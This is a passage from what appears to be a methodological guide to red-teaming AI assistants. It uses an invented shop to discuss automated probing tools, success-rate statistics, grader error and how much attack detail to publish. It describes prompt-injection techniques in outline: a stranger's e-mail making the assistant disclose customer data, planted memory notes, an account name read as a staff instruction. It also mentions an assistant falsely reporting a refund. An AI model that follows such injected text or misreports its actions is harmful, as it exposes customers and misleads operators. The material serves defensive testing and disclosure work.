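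Most of the companies whose testers Ren and colleagues interviewed offered no formal psychological support. One woman said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because men had complained about its effects or left. Her account covers one company, but it shows why managers should check who is doing the most distressing work.

The shop's testers will mostly read about refunds and heaters, with perhaps some abuse on the unguided days. The shop can let them turn down a task without giving a reason and set aside 15 minutes at the end of each day for them to talk. Talking to colleagues is one of the few protections with some evidence behind it, so the shop should also check that the confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent this by forbidding any discussion of the work.

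## Running the probes and reading the results

A catalogue entry names a kind of attack, but testers need specific messages to send and a rule for judging the replies. They also need to repeat each attempt, because a language model can answer the same message differently. Software can do much of this work if people choose what it tries and check what it reports. Testers then need to do some arithmetic on the resulting counts before anyone can rely on them.

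### From an entry to a test

Suppose the shop's tester takes the cell for customer data disclosed through indirect prompt injection in e-mails. She first writes a dozen e-mails by hand and reads the replies. She learns that the assistant looks up orders by surname, so she gives two of the invented customers the same surname, a step she could not have found in any published catalogue.

A tool then writes 40 versions of her most promising e-mail and sends each version five times to the copy of the assistant. All the customers in the copy are invented, so the grader can be a short program that searches each of the 200 replies for another customer's address. The tester reads every reply the program flags, and also a sample of the rest because the program would miss an abbreviated address.

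No short program can recognise dangerous heater advice. A language model could sort the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that model graders work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The shop should therefore have a heating engineer read every answer the model flags and a good share of those it passes.

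### What PyRIT automates

Microsoft's PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts for the company's red team. When Microsoft (2024) released it as open-source software, it had five parts:

| Part | What it does | What the shop would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Connects to the system under test | The copy of the assistant |
| Datasets | Hold prompts, or templates for making them | Messages that follow the catalogue entries |
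| Attack strategy | Sends one message, or several that adapt to the replies | A limit of ten messages per conversation |
| Scoring | Grades each reply | A rule for what counts as success |
| Memory | Stores the conversations and scores | Restricted access and a deletion date |

In a test of one of its Copilot assistants, Microsoft's team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft doesn't report how many faults this uncovered, so the example is evidence only of speed. The company presents PyRIT as a way to find areas that a person should explore, not as a replacement for manual testing. The current documentation, *Python Risk Identification Tool*, also describes ready-made test scenarios and a graphical interface for probing a system by hand.

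With an agent, the main problem is that the model's reply may not match what the system does. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), PyRIT does not itself model an agent's state, permissions or tool calls. If the shop's assistant writes "I have refunded 150 euros" when no money has moved, a grader that reads only the reply would record a successful attack. It would also miss a refund that the assistant paid without mentioning it. PyRIT accepts custom scoring rules, so the shop can write one that checks the dummy ledger.

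PyRIT also lacks its own catalogue of techniques. A team has to turn entries from ATLAS or its own catalogue into prompts and strategies, and any entry the team leaves out remains untested no matter how many messages the tool sends.

### Keeping the best attack in every cell

An automated search that optimizes only for success tends to repeat whatever worked, as the attacking model of Perez and colleagues did. A grid can prevent this. The program stores the best attack found so far in each cell, and a new attack can replace only the one in its own cell, so an easy success in one cell can't displace a partly working attack in a harder one.

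*T-MAP* (2026) applies this method, known as MAP-Elites, to agents that receive harmful requests from a user. Its grid has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight risk categories and eight attack styles. In each round, the program selects one cell with a successful attack and another cell at random. A language model analyzes why the first attack succeeded and why the second fell short, and the program then uses what worked in a new prompt for the randomly chosen cell. The program also records which sequences of tool calls tend to succeed.

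A grading model sorts each result into one of four levels: the agent refused, made tool calls that produced an error, did part of the harm, or did all of it. A new prompt replaces the stored one if it reaches a higher level.

*T-MAP* tests its method on an agent running GPT-5-mini in five settings, including e-mail and file handling, with 300 prompts in each. The average "realization rate", which is the share of cells (not of all prompts) whose best prompt was a fully working attack, was 57.8%, or about 37 of the 64 cells. A simpler evolutionary search, which also borrowed from successful cells but did not analyse the tool calls, reached 32.5%. *T-MAP* cautions that filled cells aren't a definitive measure of diversity. Near-copies of one attack could occupy several cells.

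*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a catalogue more directly to test hidden instructions in outside content. Its program works through a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each test scenario, a language model writes one instruction per sub-technique. If none works, the full version has the model diagnose what went wrong, then rewrites each failed instruction up to three times. The program stops at the first success or after 529 attempts.

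### Many successes from few methods

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other automated attackers on 949 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded | Techniques that succeeded at least once, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
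| PIMiner, using a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the whole taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

*Climbing the Hill* succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the full AutoPI sweep but with ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim to authority. Engineers who studied only those attacks might make the model suspicious of such claims but leave it vulnerable to other attacks, such as instructions written in French or framed as fiction.

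Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from ASPIRE, another automated attacker. A search that only built on earlier successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. Success rates can also be misleading when comparing defences. Of three defences in the same work, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%, against 12.5% for PI-Guard). None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

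The comparison favours AutoPI on variety, because variety is measured with the same taxonomy that guides AutoPI's search. When Damianakis and Psounis took 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4, while Climbing the Hill had 16.5. There is less evidence from a tougher target, Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but it succeeded in only six scenarios, compared with their five or four. The ranking of the tools is therefore less certain than the general finding that success and variety can diverge.

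Damianakis and Psounis count a technique as covered only if it succeeded at least once, so a system that resisted everything would have a coverage of zero. A team testing its own product should also report how many techniques it tried. Without that number, a reader can't distinguish techniques that failed from techniques nobody tried.

### What a hundred failures prove

If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 3%, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Testers who see no success in 100 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

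Whether such a limit is good enough depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1% would complete a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure only 0.5% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 59.4% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes almost 3,000 attempts.

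The calculation assumes independent attempts, but variants of one e-mail are not independent. If one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group of variants and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, 100 attempts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, so the limit rises from 3% to nearly 6%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for the final report.

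In skilled manual testing, attempts depend on each other even more. A tester who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out one trial in Kaur's terms. For a second trial, someone has to start again without knowing what the first tester learned. The report must also state what unit it counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

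Test attempts must resemble what people will really send, even if the attempts are independent. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. Without some reason to think that the test resembles real use, 100 failed attempts put no limit on the success rate in real use.

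A team can also check whether its testers would notice a fault. The shop could give them an old version of the assistant with a known weakness, without telling them what the weakness is. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a test campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable system, and its failure would be weak evidence that the system is acceptable.

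### Small chances over many attempts

An attack with a 2% success rate is still a risk because the attacker can repeat it. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. The same calculation applies without an attacker. If the assistant answers 2% of heater questions dangerously and 50 customers each ask one, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets dangerous advice.

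Repeating the same wording helps an attacker less if the 2% success rate is unevenly spread across wordings. Suppose one wording in 50 always works and the other 49 never do. An attacker who picks one wording and sends it 50 times has a 2% chance of success, while one who tries all 50 is certain to succeed. The shop's report should therefore give the results for each wording as well as the overall rate.

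### What a grader's mistakes do to a small rate

Graders make two kinds of mistake, and when real successes are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 attacks succeed. The grader catches 90% of the successes but also wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attack failed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
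| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The reported success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 flags (73%) are false. A developer might delay a release over faults that mostly don't exist.

A team can correct the reported success rate if it knows what share of successes the grader catches (the catch rate) and what share of failures it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate). It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. With a reported rate of 6.7%, a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected rate is (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 2%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the grader really flags 4% of failures, the corrected rate is 3.1%, and if it flags 6%, the corrected rate is only 0.8%.

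Having a person read all 67 flagged replies is safer. This removes the false alarms and leaves 18 real successes, or 1.8%. The two missed successes are much harder to find, because a random sample of 100 unflagged replies has only about a one-in-five chance of containing at least one of them.

Developers often check one model's grades with another model. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both attacker and grader, then had GPT-5.4 grade 178 attempts again. In 92.1% of cases, the two models agreed on whether harm had occurred. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 reported harm and Claude Haiku did not, so the original grader may have been too lenient. Even when the models agree, both could have missed the same kind of harm, so a person who knows the subject still has to check a sample.

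### When two success rates cannot be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must stand for quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

One published comparison fails the first condition. Its researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their new jailbreak method and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. For the new method, they generated 392 replies to each harmful request and graded the most promising one, but for GCG they generated only one reply. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The higher rate might therefore come from the extra tries.

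Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works by itself. They sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the replies set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but anyone who claims a new attack is effective should first show that it beats repetition.

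Requests that aren't actually harmful can make an attack success rate meaningless. In the earlier study, ten of the 160 "harmful" requests concerned political activities that OpenAI's rules supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering the harmless ones was not a failure, but it still raised the attack success rate.

Using the same grader for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the grader correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish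 a grader's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites a survey that found no consensus on how to judge whether a jailbreak has worked.

The success rate in Dingeto and Leeney's work depends on several smaller choices. They count partial successes as successes and allow up to five attempts per scenario. In a test with 96 scenarios, retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Letting the attacker adapt its text seemed to add another 8.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −4 to +21, so the true effect could be zero. In up to 14 of the 215 scenarios per model, their software failed to produce a usable attack. They exclude these scenarios from the total in one passage of the paper and count them as failed attacks in another. If 69 attacks succeeded and 14 scenarios had no usable attack,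 the success rate would be 34% under the first rule and 32% under the second.

To tell whether a fix helped, the team should test the old and new versions with the same requests, number of tries, success criterion and instructions to testers, since the instructions alone can change the attack success rate. The team should also check the grader's accuracy on both versions. If the new version writes longer and more apologetic replies, for example, the grader may misjudge them more often.

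### The shop's six cells

The shop's results below are invented. A person confirmed every success. Where there were no successes, the interval runs from zero to the 95% upper limit.

| Cell | Severity | Attempts | Successes | 95% interval for the rate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, unsafe advice | 5 | 300 | 6 | 0.7% to 4.3% | Questions in other languages; products other than heaters |
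| Chat, data disclosed | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0% to 3% | Three of the eight listed techniques; conversations longer than ten messages |
| E-mails, unsafe advice | 5 | 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | Whether a follow-up question would correct the advice |
| E-mails, data disclosed | 4 | 200 | 4 | 0.5% to 5% | Instructions in attachments; how many other wordings would work |
| Chat, refund wrongly paid | 3 | 60 | 9 | 7% to 27% | Whether one person could repeat it from many accounts |
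| Stored notes, unsafe advice | 5 | 40 | 10 | 13% to 41% | How often a stranger could plant the false note |

Across all rows, 32 of 800 attempts succeeded, but this 4% rate depends on how the testers divided their time. If they had left the tool running overnight and added 1,000 failed attempts to get customer data in chat, the rate would have fallen to 1.8% without any change to the assistant. The combined rate also gives a refund of 40 euros the same weight as a possible fire.

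The interval for the row without successes overlaps with the one for unsafe advice in chat, so the shop can't conclude that the assistant leaks data less often than it gives dangerous advice. The limit of 3% also doesn't apply to the three listed techniques that the testers didn't try.

In the e-mail test for disclosed data, all four successes came from one of the 40 wordings. The interval in the table was calculated as if the 200 attempts were independent, so it is too narrow. Counting by wording gives one success in 40, with an interval from about 0.1% to 13%, though an engineer would learn more from reading the one successful e-mail than from either interval.

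In the stored-notes test, the testers placed the false note in the file themselves, so the 25% rate is the chance that the assistant gives unsafe advice once the note is there. If a stranger could plant such a note in one attempt out of 20, the whole attack would succeed about 1.25% of the time, but nobody has measured how often planting succeeds.

The shop should publish the number of techniques tried alongside these rates, although trying every technique would not prove that the testers had tried each one hard enough. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker used only text that imitates the format of a conversation, the model withstood it in just 36%, so the general attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique.

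The success rates and the number of techniques tried cover only attacks that are in the catalogue. On one of the unguided days, a tester changed the name on her customer account to a sentence about refunds, and the assistant treated it as a message from staff. The shop's software passed account names to the model with every chat. The grid had no row for account names, so the 800 attempts in its six cells could not have revealed the problem.

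## Keeping the catalogue from becoming a guide to misuse

The details that let a defender reproduce a flaw also help an attacker, and a catalogue collects them in one place. When a tester got the shop's AI assistant to email her another customer's address, the engineer repairing the fault needed her exact message to reproduce the leak and check his fix. A fraudster could have used the same message on the live assistant before it was fixed.

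The team can ease this conflict by writing each finding at several levels of detail and giving each level only to the people who need it. It then has to decide how much to publish, which experienced teams disagree about.

### Four levels of detail

The record format of Bullwinkel and colleagues already separates techniques from procedures. Adding a broader level above these two and a payload level below them gives four levels. The storage locations and expiry dates are invented.

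| Level | What it contains | Who needs it | Where the shop keeps it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | A name and a sentence about the harm | Managers, customers, other shops | A public page | Never, but someone rereads it once a year |
| Technique with conditions and mitigation | What the attacker must control, what the system must allow, and what prevents the harm | Engineers, suppliers, testers elsewhere | The internal catalogue, and a public page after the repair | When the system or the mitigation changes |
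| Reproducible procedure | Accounts, settings, order of steps, number of attempts | The tester, the engineer, whoever does the retest | A restricted file that records who opens it | When the shop retires the entry |
| Working payload | The exact text, file or code | The testers, and the engineer for the examples he repairs against | A separate encrypted file | Six months after the test, unless a retest still uses it |

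On the expiry date, someone has to decide whether to delete the material, renew it or publish it. A payload that no longer works on any version has little use, and keeping it only adds to what a thief could steal. A procedure may become harmless once the shop removes the feature it relied on, and other shops might then learn from it.

The levels are easy to mix by accident. If the tester pastes her whole conversation into a repair ticket, everyone who can read tickets has the payload. The records of an automated testing tool carry the same risk because they contain every message it sent. Any file that combines levels has to follow the strictest rule that applies to any of them.

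The hardest distinction to make is between a technique and a procedure, because each condition added to the description of a technique brings it closer to instructions. The shop can test a draft by asking a competent person who has never seen the attack to reproduce it from the draft in the isolated copy of the assistant. If they succeed within an hour, the draft belongs in the restricted file. It makes sense to run the same test with a language model, since attackers have those too.

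One of Microsoft's published case studies shows that a record can include a procedure field without becoming a guide to misuse. Testers connected a language model to speech software so that it could talk people into a scam. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the procedure in three short steps, which is enough for an engineer to learn which parts an attacker would combine. They leave out the wording that made the model comply, so a scammer would still have to find a prompt that works.

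### One finding, written twice

At the first level, the shop's finding about e-mails needs only one sentence: "The assistant can treat text in a stranger's e-mail as an instruction, and may then disclose another customer's data in its reply." That is enough for a manager to decide whether the problem matters and for a customer to understand what went wrong.

The second level, again with invented details, looks like this:

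| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection through e-mail |
| What the attacker must control | The text of one e-mail; no customer account is necessary |
| What the system must allow | The assistant reads e-mails from unknown senders, can look up any customer's order while it does so, and replies without a check |
| Impact | A stranger receives another customer's name or address |
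| Mitigation | The order software returns only orders that belong to the sender's confirmed address |
| How to check the mitigation | Ask the order software directly for a second test customer's order; it should refuse |
| Evidence | 4 successes in 200 attempts, all from one of 40 wordings |
| Not tested | Instructions in attachments |

Another shop could use this entry without seeing the successful e-mail. It could check whether its own order software gives out any customer's record on request, and fix the software if so. Most defenders who didn't build the system need only this much detail.

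The third level would list the test accounts, the versions and settings, the order of the steps and the log entries that should appear. It would also record that this assistant looks up orders by surname, a detail that mainly helps someone attacking this shop. The fourth level would contain the e-mail and the 39 wordings that failed, because one of those might succeed against a different model.

### Five questions before a release

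*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) offers a theoretical framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Two of its factors are whether adequate defences are possible and whether outsiders would discover the same thing anyway. Some invented figures show why these two factors matter so much.

Suppose 1,000 shops use the same assistant software, which has a flaw that can be fixed. Without publicity, 200 shops would install the fix this month. If 5% of the other 800 are attacked, there are 40 victims. If the details are published, 600 shops install the fix instead of 200, but the attack rate among the remaining 400 rises to 15%. That makes 60 victims, so publication does more harm than good in this case.

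If fraudsters already trade the method among themselves, the rate without publication might be 12%. Publication would still lead to 60 victims, but silence would lead to 96, so the shops are better off with publication. If no repair exists, publication at the first pair of rates raises the number of victims from 50 to 150, unless the shops can switch off the vulnerable feature.

Nobody will know these rates in a real case, but the shop can still ask about what determines them. It should ask the questions below separately for each level of detail.

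| Question | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| What does the text add to what is already public? | If a stranger could find the same detail in an hour, secrecy protects little |
| How severe is the harm? | If it could kill people or is impossible to reverse, keep procedures and payloads back even after a repair |
| Does a fix exist, and have people installed it? | If not, wait, or publish only what lets people protect themselves |
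| How many other systems share the flaw? | If there are others, tell their makers before the public |
| Would a less detailed version serve defenders? | If so, publish that version |

The answers favour publishing the second-level entry about e-mails. Indirect prompt injection is common knowledge, the harm is serious but limited to one address at a time, and the shop can repair its own order software within weeks. Other shops may have the same weakness, so their suppliers should hear about it first. The e-mail itself is riskier to publish because its wording is new, it may work elsewhere, and nobody can promise that the supplier will train the model to ignore it. The table already gives most defenders what they need, so the shop has no good reason to publish the e-mail.

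Failures that involve no attacker need less secrecy. If an ordinary question about a heater gets a dangerous answer, hiding the question protects nobody, because customers will keep asking it. The shop should share the question with the manufacturer and other shops as soon as possible, leaving out only the dangerous instructions in the answer or marking them clearly as wrong.

The person who decides whether to publish should be neither the tester, who may want credit for a clever attack, nor the manager whose product looks bad. That person should record the reason for the decision and a date to review it. If the only reason left for withholding an attack is embarrassment, which is not among the five questions, the shop should publish it.

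### The case for openness

Defenders and the models they train both learn from seeing attacks. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to resist attacks that a second model invented. On one safety benchmark, attacks on the original agent succeeded 49.1% of the time. Training against a fixed attacking model lowered this to 31.0%. When the attacking model kept learning from its failures, the rate fell to 22.9%, and a further refinement of the training lowered it to 17.8%. A list of attack names would not have been enough to train the agent. The results suggest that defenders benefit from realistic, up-to-date attacks, though the experiment used only one small model, Qwen3-8B.

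Outsiders also need details to check a claim. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that one comparison of jailbreaks was unfair only because they could find out how the researchers had run it. Feffer and colleagues found that some red-team reports print the full instructions to testers, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing any instructions. Readers of reports in the last group can't tell whether a low success rate reflects a safe system or a weak test. If the exact instructions are too risky to share, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing them by features such as their length, whether they gave examples and how they defined harm, which amounts to a second-level description of the test.

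A third argument is that attackers often already know the jailbreaks. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than machine-optimised ones. Withholding a jailbreak from a catalogue achieves little if thousands of people have already shared it. However, the jailbreaks people share may differ from the ones criminals use. The argument also doesn't apply to a payload that one tester discovered last week.

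### The case for restriction

Flaws in models can take much longer to repair than flaws in ordinary software. Engineers can update an outdated component, as they did in Microsoft's video-processing application, but no update makes a model reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's e-mail. Developers can train the model to do this better, but a published attack may still work some of the time, and its text will remain available for as long as it does.

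Attacks developed against one model may also transfer to others. Wang and colleagues took the attacking model they had trained against Qwen3-8B and tried its attacks on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5, which it had not trained against. Its success rate was 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B, up from 43.7% before that training, and 22.5% against GPT-5, up from 12.3%.

These rates exaggerate what a stranger could do to the shop, because the attacking model wrote the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results, while a stranger controls only one e-mail. The experiment also shows that skill at inventing attacks transfers, though not that one fixed payload works everywhere. That is still a reason to assume that other systems share a flaw until someone has checked.

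The argument that has gained the most force since 2019 is that language models can now act on written instructions. A detailed procedure used to help only readers with the skill and patience to follow it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that models can carry out long attacks on real systems, so a procedure may soon be almost as useful to an unskilled attacker as a finished tool.

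Language models can extract attacks from published papers, which weakens one common argument for secrecy, that scattered information is hard to use. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) built the Palo Alto Networks taxonomy largely this way. An attacker could do the same, so a technique in an obscure public paper is hardly more secret than one in a famous paper. This favours openness about anything already in print, but it is also a reason to be careful with details that nobody has published.

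Much of the dispute disappears once both sides say which level of detail they mean. Most defenders need to know the technique and its mitigation, and publishing these rarely helps an attacker much. The risk that attacks will be automated or transferred to other models comes mostly from publishing procedures and payloads, which relatively few defenders need. The difficult cases are those where outsiders can't check a claim without the raw attacks.

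### How far the experience with software carries over

People who argue for openness often cite conventional software, where publishing a flaw warns users and presses the maker to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that this reasoning only partly applies to AI research, because whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether a defence exists and how easily it spreads. A software update protects every customer who installs it from the flaw. Many AI weaknesses have no such update, and in the invented example the benefit of publication came entirely from shops that installed one.

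Comparisons of attacks on software before and after someone publishes exploit code, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw, are hard to interpret as evidence of the effect of publication. Researchers tend to write exploit code for serious flaws in popular products, which criminals would probably attack anyway, so a rise in attacks after publication need not be a result of it. The comparisons are also hard to apply to AI systems, because a reader can reword a jailbreak in seconds, while adapting exploit code takes some skill.

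Forum activity doesn't show whether publishing a jailbreak changes what malicious users do, but AI developers are in a better position to find out. A developer could search its logs for the text of a published jailbreak and count the accounts that used it in the weeks before and after publication. It could then check how many of those accounts went on to do something harmful and how many belonged to curious people who stopped after one try. The count would miss reworded copies and any use on models that people run on their own computers, but it would still help answer the question.

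Until better evidence is available, it seems sensible to decide what to publish, and when, by which part of the system needs repair. If the shop's order software returns the wrong customer's record, that is an ordinary software flaw, and the shop can follow the usual practice of repairing it first and publishing soon afterwards. If the model follows a stranger's instruction, a repair may be partial and slow, so the shop can publish the protections around the model but withhold the wording of the instruction. When a finding involves both weaknesses, as the e-mail leak does, the shop can apply both rules.

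### What five projects chose

Five projects described earlier have released, or plan to release, material that could help attackers. They set different limits on what they release.

| Project | What the public gets | What the project holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues | The taxonomy, attack records, software and the instructions to the model | No new attacks or exploit code to hold back |
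| Microsoft's PyRIT | The complete testing tool, with ready-made prompts | Nothing in the tool itself |
| MITRE's emulation code | Code that imitates attacks on chatbots, once MITRE releases it | Not yet clear |
| The experiment of Feffer and colleagues | The method, the source texts and shortened examples | The raw attacks and replies, except on request |
| AgentSafeEvo, by Wang and colleagues | The training method, a list of attack types and the attacker's prompt template | The process that produced the first attacks |

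Iyer and colleagues released their data under a Creative Commons licence that requires users to give credit, and their software under the similarly permissive MIT licence. They say the release is not intended for generating new attacks or automating exploitation, but neither licence forbids such uses. They argue that the entries are too abstract for anyone to reproduce an attack without the source papers, all of which are public.

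This argument is largely convincing for single entries. The model that read the papers had to supply a concrete example of each attack, but the listed fields of the released records don't include examples. This omission gives only weak protection, because anyone can rerun the released software on the same papers.

The collection as a whole does add something new, because it works as an index. For instance, Iyer and colleagues report that an attack missing from all six of their benchmarks succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for GCG on the same requests, and they cite the paper that describes it. This helps developers, who can't defend against an attack they have never heard of, but it also saves attackers a good deal of reading. Publication still seems right here, because the papers were already public and the gaps are in general benchmarks. A list of the untested parts of one live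 product would be much more dangerous, so the shop's own list of seven untested cells belongs in the internal catalogue until someone has tested them or switched off the features concerned.

PyRIT can send attacks as well as describe them. It began as a set of one-off scripts at Microsoft, so a competent attacker could presumably write a substitute. PyRIT probably helps attackers less than it helps small teams that can't afford to build their own tool. It contains no secrets about a particular product until someone tests that product with it, and the user then has to protect the results.

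MITRE's planned release falls between a description and a tool. According to Cunningham and Dotter, its first scenarios imitate prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and users can choose which model to test. In May 2026, MITRE intended to publish the code with ATLAS and later connect it to Caldera, its software for imitating attackers. The code is a third-level procedure, but it attacks a practice target, which makes it far less dangerous than a procedure against a named company's chatbot. Under the five questions, MITRE should look hardest at how much work someone would need to do to aim the code at a real system.

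Feffer and colleagues are more cautious. They do not publish their raw collection of attacks and replies, but offer it on request to researchers and to the safety teams of affected developers. Before any release, they will notify the developers of the five main target models. In one printed example, a model gave usable instructions for making a poison, and they cut the reply before the operative steps so that readers could see that the attack worked without learning how to make the poison.

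The paper argues that little of its content gives attackers anything new, because others had already published the attack method and the source texts. The exception is the general finding about how instructions affect success. It could help an attacker slightly, for example by suggesting that worked examples are useful, but other red teams need it to interpret their own results. Access on request also lets someone check the grading, but it requires someone to keep reading and judging requests years later. The paper could be clearer about this arrangement, since one statement lists the raw attacks among the supplementary material and another says that they are not public.

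Wang and colleagues withhold a different part. They used a commercial model to turn about 10,000 ordinary tasks into harmful ones as initial training data for their attacking model, and they don't release the prompts or the details of that process. They do print the template that the trained attacker uses, along with its six types and thirteen subtypes of attack. The restriction probably hinders someone with only a small model, because they report that an untrained attacker can't reliably produce valid tasks. It does less to stop someone with a stronger model, who could try the printed template directly. It also prevents other researchers from fully checking how the training data was produced. A restriction is worth that drawback only if it removes the part that attackers would find hardest to replace.

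### Coordinated disclosure and the problem of many owners

Anyone who finds a flaw should tell the people who can repair it before publishing. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports to them privately, agrees on a delay, and publishes when it ends. Ordinary software often has one maker to tell, but the shop's e-mail leak involves at least the shop, the supplier of the model, and the firm that sells the connection between the assistant and the mailbox. If the attack's wording works on other models, their developers need to know too.

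Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when their models might have the same flaw, although eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate with other organisations in some way. The person who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell and fill in a separate form for each recipient. Many of the researchers they consulted did not know about some of the reporting channels, and developers often have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues link this confusion to the habit of posting jailbreaks on social media.

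The rules about which flaws count also differ. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its programme for security flaws, and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues, building on their 2025 proposal, argue for accepting every kind of flaw. People using their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, first state whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. They also state whether the report involves sexual material depicting children. If it does, the tool directs them to the proper authorities and does not forward the report, since sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

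For all other flaws, the finder writes one report and can send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The report is machine-readable, so naming an affected model is enough to add its developer to the recipients. Majumdar and colleagues describe a variation in which recipients subscribe to labels. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, while a government agency subscribes to all reports with consequences for cybersecurity. Reports would then reach organisations the finder has never heard of, but somebody would have to check who the subscribers are.

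Sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it early, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three recipients and 18% with ten. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an even more attractive target. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy and lets the finder choose who receives the report, but these measures can't protect the copies that recipients store.

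The levels of detail reduce the damage from a leak. The shop can send every recipient the second-level entry, which is enough to judge whether a system is likely to have the weakness. It then sends the procedure only to those who reply from a confirmed security contact, and the e-mail only to those who can't reproduce the fault with the procedure.

### How long to wait

The delay has to give recipients time to make repairs without letting them postpone publication for ever. An invented schedule for the e-mail leak might be:

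| Day | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Switches off order lookups for e-mails; sends the second-level entry to the model's supplier and the mailbox firm within the same hour, with a publication date |
| 7 | Gives the procedure to recipients who have named a contact |
| 30 | Has repaired its own order software and tells the others how |
| 60 | Asks for progress, and grants one extension of 30 days to anyone with a dated plan |
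| 90, or 120 with an extension | Publishes the second-level entry and keeps the e-mail back |

Sending the first reports at the same time matters if the recipients compete. A supplier told a month early could fix its own product and advertise the fix while its rivals' customers are still exposed.

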